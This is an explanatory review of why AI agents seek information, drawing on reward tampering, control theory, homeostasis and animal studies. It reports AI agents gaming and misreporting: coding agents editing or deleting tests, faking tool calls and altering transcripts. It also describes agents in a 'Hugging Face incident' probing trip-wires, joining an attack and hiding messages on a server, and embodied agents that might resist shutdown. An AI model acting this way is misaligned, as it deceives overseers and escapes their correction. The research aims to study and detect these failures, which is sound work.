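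The other remedy, which Hibbard proposed, calculates reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it taped a picture to its lens doesn't believe there is a diamond there, so it gets no reward for the picture. The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, though, and retraining can change how the agent encodes them. If the code (0.9, 0.1) first means "probably a diamond" and later means "probably a rock", the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task.

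An agent with no incentive to tamper with its data can still have an incentive to seek information. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that learn their goal from a user and gain nothing by distorting the user's answers. Such an agent may still benefit from more informative answers, and it could try to get them by forcefully interrogating the user.

An agent may tamper with its reward as an experiment to learn what determines it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that doesn't know whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on the number someone types at a keyboard. An agent that maximises expected reward would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out. The paper's pessimistic agent judges each plan by the model under which the plan earns the least reward, among those it considers plausible. Taking over the keyboard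 earns little if the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, so this agent leaves the keyboard alone.

### What trained models did to tests and records

Many forms of cheating in software tests leave the source of the data intact. For example, an agent can exploit a weak test by writing the expected answers into its program. A better test helps against this, but not against an agent that can edit the test and so change the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats manipulating the measurement as a special case of reward hacking and argues that it needs different safeguards.

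*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, even on clearly specified problems. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file, so this kind of tampering was less widespread in the study than other forms of reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including skipping checks and tampering with grading functions. The models took a shortcut in between 0% and 13.9% of cases, and reinforcement learning was associated with higher rates. These rates cover all the shortcuts, so the share of cases that involved altering a source is smaller. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, which is consistent with agents searching more widely when honest methods fail. In 72% of the cheating runs, the agent wrote out a reason for what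 it did.

The labels can also be too broad. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates changes to tests and expected results from changes to the software that runs the tests. One of its examples of test tampering is an agent that was told not to modify any tests, acknowledged the instruction, and wrote a separate test file to run. This may have broken the spirit of the instruction, but it left the existing tests unchanged. If the agent only wanted to reproduce the fault, it was gathering new evidence.

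The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes such behaviour to sparse supervision and fragile test environments. A grader that checks only the final state does not constrain the steps an agent takes to reach it. Checking those steps may also have limits. Agents faked tool calls during the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that an agent that expects someone to read its transcript may try to alter the transcript too.

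### Surer and more wrong

An agent that alters the source of its data can become more confident and less accurate at the same time. The agent in the earlier example expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a precision of 1. Suppose the room is really at 16 and the thermometer has a precision of 3. The last column of the table gives the agent's surprise if it then learned the true temperature.

| | Belief | Variance of belief | Surprise at the truth, in nats |
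|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 20 | 1 | 8.9 |
| After an honest reading of 16 | 17 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| After trusting a thermometer warmed to 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

The agent's uncertainty falls by about 0.69 nats of entropy whether or not the reading has been altered. The unaltered reading brings the agent closer to the truth, but the altered one leaves it as far from the truth as before and much more confident.

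An agent becomes more certain and less accurate when it makes the thermometer's reading stop reflecting the temperature but still trusts the reading. An agent that remembered warming the thermometer would ignore the reading and keep its original belief and uncertainty. Forgetting is therefore dangerous, as are edits by other agents and unnoticed side effects of the agent's own commands. When an agent tampers knowingly, the person who reads its report may become more certain and less accurate instead.

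Heating the room is different, because the agent is then right that the room is at 20 degrees, though it can still be wrong about the cause. Similarly, the bank with the stable forecast correctly believes that half its borrowers default, but it would be mistaken to conclude that they would default regardless of its forecast.

An observer can't distinguish these cases from learning by watching the agent's uncertainty fall. Accurate predictions aren't enough either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. The observer needs evidence that the agent could not influence:

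| What the agent did | Its predictions fit new data from the same source | An instrument it could not touch agrees | A copy of the world without its actions agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | yes | yes | yes |
| Changed the sensor or record | yes | no | no |
| Changed the world | yes | yes | no |

In software, a developer can fairly easily check an agent's results against a second set of tests that the agent can't change, and can rerun the original project from a saved copy. If the agent may have influenced the people who supply its data, people who never dealt with it can provide data for comparison.

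Society can't be restored from a saved copy, but a bank could vary its forecasts at random among similar borrowers. If 20% defaulted under a forecast of zero and 32% under a forecast of 20%, the difference would show that the forecasts affect defaults. Without such an experiment, the bank could mistake the effects of other economic changes for the effect of its forecasts. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect, in a continuous stream of data, the drift that a model's own predictions cause. Krueger and colleagues instead checked whether two training methods that reached the same accuracy had changed the users by different amounts.

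These checks can show that an agent changed the source of its data, but not that it misbehaved. A coding agent that repairs a program as requested produces the same pattern as any other agent that changes its source, so the observer also has to know what the user authorised.

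## What control theory predicts about probing and checking

A thermostat also changes what it measures next, because the heater it switches on warms the room. This is an example of negative feedback, in which a controller subtracts a sensor's reading from a set point and acts to reduce the difference, called the error.

Suppose a room loses 1 degree an hour through an open window, and a controller adds enough heat each hour to remove half the error. With a set point of 20 degrees, the room settles at 18, where the heater replaces the degree lost each hour. A controller that also adds up its past errors would close the remaining 2-degree gap. Neither controller measures the weather or the window. A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that doubling the heater's power would not change an ordinary thermostat's performance, except in extreme cold.

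A thermostat corrects errors without any estimate of what its heater can do, and it never runs the heater just to test it. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps correcting an error isn't necessarily looking for information.

### When the best controller has no reason to probe

A crude controller such as a thermostat does not experiment, and under some conditions even the best possible controller has no reason to. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has to steer the process and may also have to disturb it to learn how it responds. He called this dual control.

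The second job disappears if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic (it grows with the square of the error), and the controller knows every parameter. The controller may still be unsure of the system's present state, because its sensor is noisy. Suppose its estimate of a temperature has a variance of 2 before a reading, and the sensor's noise has a variance of 1. After the reading, the estimate's variance is 2/3 whatever the heater did, because heating changes the estimate but not its precision. Every action brings the same information, ½ · ln 3 or about 0.55 nats, so the controller can't learn more by choosing one action over another. The best controller treats its estimate as if it were exact, a policy known as certainty equivalence.

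A surprising reading moves the estimate but leaves the variance at 2/3, so the controller has no reason to take an extra reading. An agent that checks again after a surprise acts as if its model of the system might be wrong, which is often sensible in practice.

Small changes to the conditions bring back a reason to choose actions for what they reveal. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, keeps the system linear but makes the sensor noisier as the state moves away from zero. Staying at zero still yields 0.55 nats of information, while moving to 2 yields only 0.17. People use the same effect when they walk closer to a sign to read it. Corva also cites a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that active inference agents, though designed to seek information, have no incentive to explore in the ordinary linear-Gaussian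 case, because the information term in expected free energy is the same for every plan.

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controller's actions do not affect the variance of its estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) examines a single decision and shows why certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions do affect that variance. An action may change how much the controller learns without changing its expected future cost. In that case the information gain has no value for control, and the controller can ignore it.

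### The cautious controller

Unknown parameters are the usual reason to probe. Suppose a controller has to bring an outcome to 10. It chooses an action u, and the outcome is the gain times u. The controller does not know the gain, but its estimate has a mean of 1 and a variance of σ². Its expected squared miss is

(u − 10)² + σ²u²

which is smallest at

u = 10 / (1 + σ²)

| Variance of the gain | Cautious action | Expected squared miss | Expected squared miss if u = 10 |
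|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

A controller that relies on its best guess of the gain picks 10 in every row. The cautious controller takes smaller actions as it becomes less certain, because a larger action magnifies any error in its estimate of the gain.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule of the same form and explain how it can trap the controller. If the outcome also contains noise with a variance of N, the variance of the gain after one action is

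σ²N / (u²σ² + N)

so small actions teach little. Take N = 25. With a variance of 4, an action of 10 would cut the variance to about 0.24, but the cautious action of 2 only cuts it to about 2.4. With a variance of 100, the cautious action is about 0.1 and the variance falls only to 96. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. If the gain also drifts enough to add 4 to the variance each round, the controller becomes less and less certain for as long as its estimate stays near 1. It has all the time it needs to learn, but it never does enough to learn anything.

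Deliberate probing solves this by accepting a worse result now for a better one later. Suppose the gain is either 3 or −1 with equal probability, which again gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and the sensor can distinguish two outcomes only if they differ by at least 12. The cautious action of 2 produces either 6 or −2, which the sensor cannot distinguish, so the gain remains unknown. The expected loss is 80 in each round, or 160 over two rounds. An action of 3 produces either 9 or −3, which the sensor can distinguish. Its expected loss in the first round is 85, which is 5 more than the cautious action's, but it reveals the gain, so the controller can hit the target exactly in the second round and avoid the loss of 80.

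With only one round left, the cautious action is best. Klenske and Hennig note that probing therefore appears only when the controller plans at least two steps ahead. Most problems are too hard to solve exactly, so engineers use approximations, such as adding small test signals or changing the cost function. An exploration bonus is another approximation, so the curiosity bonuses described earlier can stand in for a calculation in which information is only a means to an end. But unless the designer reduces the bonus as the deadline approaches, the agent will keep probing when it can no longer use the result.

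Dual control thus predicts that an agent will probe early, but the evidence is mixed. In the office tasks of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the models that asked questions asked their first one about halfway through on average, later than is usually optimal under the theory. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for trip-wire volunteers among those with little budget left. That is late for an agent acting alone, but it makes sense if the agents are treated as one controller, because the group loses least by experimenting with a member that is about to stop anyway.

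### Behaviour as the control of perception

William Powers, a control engineer, applied negative feedback to all behaviour. His 1973 book set out perceptual control theory, in which people and animals act to keep their perceptions at internal reference values. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone in a shower who compares how warm the water feels with how warm it should feel and adjusts the hot tap. If the supply turns colder, the person turns the tap further to keep the felt temperature steady. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) contrasts this theory with mainstream control engineering, which concentrates on a system's outputs and makes less use of hierarchies. Powers arranged control loops in layers, with higher loops setting the reference values for lower ones.

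A loop of this kind controls the reading rather than what the reading measures. A coding agent whose only reference is "the tests pass" can therefore meet it equally well by repairing the program or by editing the tests. To favour repairing the program, the agent would need another reference, perhaps for following instructions, that it would fail to meet if it edited the tests.

Powers also proposed a test for finding out what a system controls. It rests on the hypothesis, stated in *Ensoul* (2023), that a controlled variable should change less than usual when something disturbs it. A researcher picks a candidate variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and applies the disturbance. If opening a window would cool an unheated room by 8 degrees, but this room cools by only half a degree while its heater runs for longer, its temperature is probably under control.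 The longer heating matters because things can also stay put passively. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) gives the example of a nail, which holds an object in place against a force but is not a control system because it draws on no source of energy.

The disturbance is necessary because observation alone can mislead. When a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady, the heater's output varies a lot but the temperature barely changes, so the two may be almost uncorrelated even though the heater warms the room. A researcher who only reads an agent's transcripts could similarly miss the variable that the agent's actions are keeping steady.

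The test could help show whether an agent seeks information for its own sake. A researcher could let an agent establish a fact, wait until the fact no longer matters to the task, and then add a credible report that contradicts it. An agent that controls its own uncertainty would check the fact again to restore its confidence, even if checking used up steps, while an agent that needs the fact only for the task would ignore the contradiction. There is little evidence that agents generally control their uncertainty in this way. When Zhang and Li edited data files to contradict a textbook answer, most runs that kept the answer never mentioned the conflict, even though it mattered to the task.

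According to *Ensoul*, a successful test identifies what a system controls during a particular task, but not everything the system could control or how to change its reference value.

The theory itself has a larger gap. A summary on LessWrong, a discussion site, reports complaints that the theory does little to narrow down what a mind could be like, doesn't explain how information is created, and leaves no clear place for priors and updates. These complaints come from blog posts and comments rather than a systematic review, but they matter for agents that gather data. A loop that compares readings with references doesn't explain how an agent stores the location of a useful file or comes up with a new method after the known ones fail. Powers proposed that persistent error causes random changes to the loops until the error falls. This is closer to the slow trial and error of training than to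 an agent thinking of a new method within minutes.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much narrower theorem than its title suggests. If every successful controller did need a model of its surroundings, as the title implies, competent agents would need information to build one, and some information seeking would follow from competence alone.

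In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator chooses an act, and the two together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3 and the outcome is the state plus the act. A regulator that chooses 3, 2 and 1 respectively always produces 4, so the entropy is zero.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes chooses one act and sometimes another in the same state. If the acts led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome was already more common. In an optimal regulator, all the acts used in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one act to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

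Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their notion of a model is far too weak, since a regulator that just copies the system's state would qualify. He also points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the state, so it has no reason to seek more. The theorem also counts a regulator as good if it keeps the entropy of the outcome low, even when the outcome is bad. A thermostat that reliably held a home at 350°F (about 177°C) would qualify.

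Commenters disagree about whether the theorem covers ordinary thermostats, which sense the outcome rather than the disturbance, and whether splitting the loop into time steps makes them fit. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem applies whether a regulator senses the outcome or the disturbance, but they consider correction after the fact inferior because some error has to occur first. Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air. Its nerves detect the cold at the skin, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. A regulator that senses causes can act before an error appears, which is a better reason to want information than the theorem gives.

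Wentworth proves a stronger result under stronger conditions. The regulator must decide optimally, receive information in two stages, and store as little as possible in between. The decision problem must also vary enough with the later information that any difference in belief could change the best decision. Under these conditions, the regulator must store something equivalent to the Bayesian posterior. An agent that writes a summary before it knows its next question is in a similar position. If it notes only that a fault is "probably in the configuration file", it can choose where to look first, but it can't decide whether to make a repair that is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Real agents neither decide optimally nor store the minimum, so the result shows what a good summary would contain but doesn't establish what their summaries actually contain.

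### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that holds for all good regulators by redefining what it means to have a model. They start with a "good set" of states that an observer wants the agent and its environment to stay in. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a collection of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

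For example, suppose a thermostat's good set is 19 to 25 degrees. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 and off at 23. From then on, the temperature is 20, 21 or 22 whenever the heater is on, and 21, 22 or 23 whenever it is off. An observer can treat those sets as the thermostat's beliefs. When the heater is on and the sensor reads 23, the thermostat switches it off, and its assigned belief becomes 21, 22 or 23. This belief is less precise than the reading, which Virgo and colleagues allow because an agent may forget details it doesn't need.

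They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The result covers agents that can't fully observe their environment, but only in deterministic, discrete-time systems.

However, these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop regulates well without seeking information. It has only one state, so an observer can assign it only one belief, which never changes. The theorem also covers a detective who rules out suspects one by one and needs beliefs that change with the evidence. In both cases, the observer chooses the goal and the interpretation. The theorem therefore allows an observer to attribute beliefs to an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent tries to improve them.

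### Where these models fit language-model agents

Control theorists derived their results for systems described by known types of equation, so applying them to language-model agents is partly an analogy. The analogy works best for agents that keep trying when something blocks them. A feedback controller changes its actions while its goal stays fixed. The agent in OpenAI's training did much the same when it lacked internet access for its spreadsheet and kept trying to reach the documents. An agent with an impossible task resembles a thermostat with a broken heater, which keeps signalling for heat because the temperature error never disappears. But the simple payoff rule from the bandit experiments also predicts persistence, so persistence alone is weak evidence that an agent contains anything like a feedback loop.

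Dual control fits some of the agents' experiments. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent whose virtual computer kept crashing built a logging system to distinguish between possible causes, which is a reasonable way to learn about a system with unknown behaviour. The noise-free repeats in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory fit less well, because a dual controller would have had no reason to make them.

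Neither model explains where an agent's set points come from. A homeowner sets a thermostat, and evolution supplies many of an animal's set points, but a language-model agent may acquire a new aim from text it reads during a run. For example, one agent rejoined the Hugging Face attack after another posted "GO". A control engineer could describe its behaviour before and after the message with two different set points, but the change depended on how the agent interpreted that word.

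The models also assume a fixed list of actions, though a dual controller may be uncertain about what each one does. The agents at OpenAI found a way to leave messages on a server meant for installing software, and the mathematics of an unknown gain doesn't describe how an agent discovers a channel like that.

Dual control is also harder to apply to agents that reason in language, because they can think of unknowns that the engineer left out of the problem. An engineer could include "strictness of the grader" as an unknown parameter, but only after someone had thought of it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came up with the possibility themselves after reading a paper.

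### How evidence could refute a control description

A control description, like an account based on payoffs, can fit almost any behaviour if the researcher chooses the controlled variable after the run. Before the run starts, the researcher therefore has to name the variable, its set point and the disturbances the agent should be able to counter.

A researcher could check the claim that a coding agent controls whether its tests pass by breaking a passing test partway through the run and making sure the agent sees the failure. The claim does not hold if the agent could restore the test but leaves it broken, if the test recovers without the agent's help, or if the agent keeps making the same kinds of change when every test already passes.

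Testing dual control needs a different experiment. An agent could adjust a numerical setting to bring a program's output to a target, with a score for each run. The documentation would either include or omit how the setting affects the output, and the agent would have either one run or ten. A probe is an action that worsens the expected result of the current run but reveals more about how the setting affects the output.

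| What drives the agent | Effect stated, one run | Effect stated, ten runs | Effect unknown, one run | Effect unknown, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution alone | no probes | no probes | no probes | no probes |
| Dual control | no probes | no probes | no probes | early probes |
| A large bonus for information | no probes | no probes | a probe | probes until it knows the effect |
| A habit of testing | a probe | probes | a probe | probes |

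The predictions assume that the agent trusts the documentation and that ordinary cautious actions reveal too little, as in the example with the coarse sensor. They also assume that the agent knows how many runs it has and expects no later use for what it learns. A probe in the third column would then be evidence against dual control, because the agent would be sacrificing its only score to learn something it could never use.

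## What homeostasis explains and where it stops

In homeostasis, an animal keeps vital variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within bounds by correcting deviations from their set points. The idea appeals to some AI researchers because agents that regulated themselves this way might stop gathering information once they had enough, just as an animal stops eating once it has eaten enough.

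Animals can also correct a deviation before it happens, for example by releasing insulin before a meal. This is called allostasis, or predictive homeostasis. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to start warming up at the cue.

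Under allostasis, an animal has a use for information even when every variable is at its set point, because it has to learn what predicts the next disturbance, so even a well-fed animal may have good reason to explore.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin combine homeostasis with reinforcement learning. They define an animal's drive as its distance from its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

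Here hᵢ is the current value of a variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the drive. The reward of an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Take two variables, food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the two deficits. An animal that is three units short of food eats one unit at a time:

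| Unit eaten | Food deficit | Reward if the animal has enough water | Reward if it is also three units short of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 → 2 | 5 | 2.88 |
| Second | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Third | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0 → one unit too much | −1 | −0.06 |

The reward from eating shrinks as the animal fills up and turns negative once the animal has had enough (satiation). Thirst also makes food less rewarding, because most of the drive then comes from a need that food can't meet.

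Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also minimises its deviations, with later deviations discounted in the same way. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states. Suppose reward is the drop in the square of an animal's food deficit. An animal whose deficit goes from 3 to 10 and then to 0 would earn 9 in total, the same as one whose deficit falls steadily from 3 to 0 in steps of 1. If the weight on reward falls by 10% at each step, the steady animal earns about 8.5 and the other earns −1.

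The theory has no term for information. An animal that doesn't yet know which actions reduce its drive learns by trying them. In a simulation, an agent that began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time never got more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Each step away from the set point brought a penalty that made the same step less likely next time. This way of exploring is safe only if disasters are many small steps away, whereas a coding agent can delete a database with one command.

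Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that animals estimate the reward of food or water from its taste, before it affects the body. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet water delivered either way satiated them equally. Reward therefore depends on an estimate, which a sweetener such as saccharin can distort, while satiation depends on the body's actual state.

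### The case for bounded goals

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that developers should give AI agents several goals, each with a set point. In place of a quantity to maximise, the agent would have a penalty to keep small:

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Each x is a quantity the agent affects, x* is its target, and w is its weight. An agent told to make 100 paperclips would lose points for making 200. Once all its targets were met, it would have no reason to act. It would also have little reason to sacrifice one goal for another, because a large deviation in one quantity counts for more than small deviations in several. Pihlakas expects such an agent to accept correction more readily, since people could change its targets at any time.

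Bounded goals limit how much an agent can gain by breaking a rule. In the earlier example, food could be replaced with an unfinished task and water with unauthorised access, whose set point is zero. The agent is three units short of finishing, so its drive is 9, which is the most it can gain by finishing. If a break-in would finish the task but put access y units off its set point, the drive afterwards would be y², so the agent refrains if y is above 3. An agent with an unbounded payoff might need an ever larger penalty as the stakes rose, but here one penalty is enough for every task with a deficit of three or less. The developer still has to set the scale correctly and get the agent to register the break-in as a deviation.

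Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, is sceptical of a similar proposal made in the blog series "The Mind in the Wheel". He points out that minimising an error is mathematically the same as maximising its negative, so describing an agent's goal as minimising an error does not make the agent safer. His main counterexample is a father who learns that a mob boss will try to kill his children in exactly ten years. Although the father has ordinary bodily drives and one goal that he can fully achieve, he would still spend the decade gathering money, allies and knowledge. Byrnes also argues that an agent designed to settle for "good enough" might remove that part of its own code, and that competitors would build tireless agents anyway.

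The father's goal is bounded but hard to reach, so a great deal of information is useful to him. Pihlakas could answer that a father with other set points, such as obeying the law, would stay within limits. Byrnes would partly agree, because he thinks social and moral drives keep most people from grabbing power. Having set points is not sufficient, so the disagreement is about whether developers can choose the right ones and make them last.

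Needs can also return after they are met. Byrnes notes that he has eaten about 40,000 meals and still wants another. Pihlakas accepts that a goal can be bounded at any one moment but unbounded over time, such as a human need for novelty that is satisfied for a day and returns the next. An agent with a daily need for new information would stop gathering it each day and start again the next, indefinitely.

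### Agents that have to maintain themselves

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) go further and propose making the agent itself vulnerable. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, they describe agents whose sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the environment and can wear out. Some states are terminal, meaning the agent can never act again after entering them. To avoid those states for a long time, an agent has to keep its options open. The researchers formalise this as empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future.

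They argue that empowerment would lead such an agent to learn how the world works, including how other agents work, and then to protect others whose help it needs. They also expect the agent to avoid drastic actions, because irreversible ones close off options.

This agent would probably seek more information than the one Pihlakas describes. Empowerment has no set point, so the agent could always benefit from another option or a better model of its surroundings. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulated agents that went straight to food when they were low on energy and explored in varied ways when they had enough.

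The evidence for care is also weaker than Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest. In one simulation they cite, agents that could see a partner's condition helped it only when their own drive included the partner's deviations, so the designers had in effect given them the motive to care. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist being shut down. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but they don't test this.

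### Language models with targets to hold

Pihlakas has also built tests of whether AI systems can pursue bounded goals. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces a set of simulated grid worlds. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the grid and gives language models only numbers. It tests GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small and now old, in sets of ten 100-step runs.

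In the simplest homeostatic task, a model had to hold one value near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Both models mostly succeeded. With two independent values, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes let one value run far above its target. The software told them their values and their reward at every step, and the reward fell when a value was too high. The table follows one run of GPT-4o mini:

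| Step | Amount added to second value | Second value's distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 44 | 75 | 871 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 100, the model was still regulating the first value, which was only 3 above its target, while it drove the second to more than a hundred times its target. In another run, it regulated both values well for about 40 steps and then kept adding to the second, which finished 227 above target.

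A different task rewarded models for accumulating two resources, with diminishing returns on each, so a balanced mixture was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a mixture, then put everything into the first resource from step 11. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. Models did better in this task when given a hint about balancing, but they still sometimes failed.

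Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures and report no overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* reports that some runs succeeded to the end, but models that started to fail usually didn't recover. The homeostatic task makes recovery slow because a model can add to a value but can't subtract from it. Once the second value was thousands of units too high, the model could only wait for random changes to bring it down.

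The researchers suggest several causes. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, or fall back on a habit of maximising that it learned in training. They could separate these two by removing the record of past actions, which they say the tasks did not strictly require. The runaway growth should largely disappear if the model was copying itself, but persist if it came from a habit of maximising.

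These tests show that a set point written in a prompt can fail to regulate a model's behaviour, even when the model follows it correctly at first. They don't measure information seeking, because the models received all the relevant information automatically.

### When to stop checking

An agent that hit all its targets could still spend its time making sure that it had. Suppose an agent has finished a piece of work that has a 1% chance of containing an error. Each check has an even chance of finding and fixing the error if it is still there. After n checks, the chance that the work is wrong is

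0.01 / 2ⁿ

If correct work earns 1 point, the first check is worth 0.005 points, the second 0.0025, and each later check half as much as the one before. An agent that maximises its chance of being right never stops if checks carry no penalty, because every check helps a little. If each check deducts 0.0001 points, the agent stops after six, since the seventh would be worth only about 0.00008. An agent that only needs to be 99.9% sure stops after four.

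The last of these rules has a weakness. If a fifth of possible errors are of a kind that no check can find, the chance of an error never falls below 0.2%, so the agent never becomes 99.9% sure.

| Rule | Checks if every error can be found | Checks if a fifth can't be found |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of being right, with free checks | no limit | no limit |
| Pay 0.0001 points per check | 6 | 6 |
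| Stop at 99.9% | 4 | no limit |
| Stop at 99.9% or after ten checks | 4 | 10 |

A confidence threshold therefore fails when the agent cannot reach it, much as with the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident. A penalty for each check works in both columns, but the number of checks rises with the stakes. If correct work earned 100 points, the agent with the penalty would stop after thirteen checks.

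A bounded target does not solve the problem by itself. An agent that has to make exactly 100 paperclips can stop making them, but it can always become a little more certain that it has 100. Penalising the squared deviation from 100 doesn't remove the incentive to keep checking, because the expected penalty equals the square of the expected deviation plus the variance of the agent's belief about the number of paperclips. Once the agent has brought the expected number as close to 100 as it can, the variance remains, and another independent count would reduce it.

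Pihlakas partly anticipates this, noting that an agent with an overly strong safety goal might devote enormous resources to verifying that it is safe, and proposes diminishing returns for safety checks too. But the checks in the example already have diminishing returns, and the agent with free checks still never stops. For the agent to stop, something has to compete with checking. Other needs could do this, because they would drift while the agent checked, but an agent with one task and spare time has nothing else to attend to.

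### Monkeys that choose to know early

Animals have competing needs, yet they still look for information that appears useless. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2009 that macaques prefer early information about a coming reward, even though knowing early can't change the reward.

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a related experiment. Monkeys chose one of three targets by looking at it, saw a symbol, and then received a large or small drink of water. The symbol always revealed the size of the drink after one target, revealed it half the time after another, and never revealed it after the third. The monkeys strongly preferred the target that was always informative, and preferred the one that was informative half the time to the one that never was.

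If water is the only variable that matters, drive reduction theory predicts no preference, because the expected amount of water is the same for all three targets. Allostasis offers a partial defence. A monkey that knows how much water is coming might prepare its body for it, so the information could have a use that the experimenter can't see. But this defence needs evidence that preparing helps.

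Another reply is that uncertainty is itself a regulated variable, like water. An animal would then have a set point for uncertainty and would find getting closer to that point rewarding. *To know or not to know?*, a review of animal research, reports that midbrain neurons that signal the value of food and water also signal the subjective value of information. It also reports that monkeys and humans prefer information more strongly when they are more uncertain, and that monkeys value it more if it comes sooner. These findings are consistent with a set point for uncertainty, but also with a simple bonus for every bit of information.

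The reply makes new predictions if uncertainty enters the drive in the same way as food and water. Under the earlier formula, with a set point of zero for uncertainty, removing one bit gives a reward of 1 to a monkey that has enough water, but only about 0.06 to a monkey three units short, because thirst dominates the drive. Removing two bits, as when there are four equally likely sizes of drink, gives a reward of 4 to a monkey that isn't thirsty. A simple bonus per bit would give 2, whether or not the monkey was thirsty.

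A rival explanation is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good. In their simplest forms, the three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation of the preference | Effect of greater thirst | Preference for early news of something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for each bit | none | equally strong |
| Regulated uncertainty | weaker preference | equally strong |
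| Savouring | stronger preference | weaker or reversed |

An experimenter could also look for a set point for uncertainty that is above zero. An animal with one would sometimes seek out uncertainty because it was too sure of what was coming. A bonus for information would not predict this behaviour.

As with other control descriptions, these predictions are a test only if the experimenter fixes the set point and the shape of the drive beforehand.

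### What could take the place of satiation

A language-model agent has nothing like an animal's body water, which runs down and has to be replenished. The model needs no food, and its weights don't wear out during a run. Searching uses electricity and computing time, but the developer or user pays for them, so they affect the agent's choices only if training or the harness makes them. The agent's set points come from training and the prompt. An animal's thirst keeps returning until it drinks, but the models in the two-value task could lose track of a target that was still in their prompt.

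Stopping is therefore largely up to the model, unless developers add a budget, such as a maximum number of searches or steps. A budget guarantees that the agent stops, but it counts useful and useless searches alike and doesn't restrain the agent before the limit. If the agent gains nothing by leaving steps unused, the budget gives it no reason to skip a check while steps remain. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the leading coordinators gave its large remaining budget as a reason to keep going.

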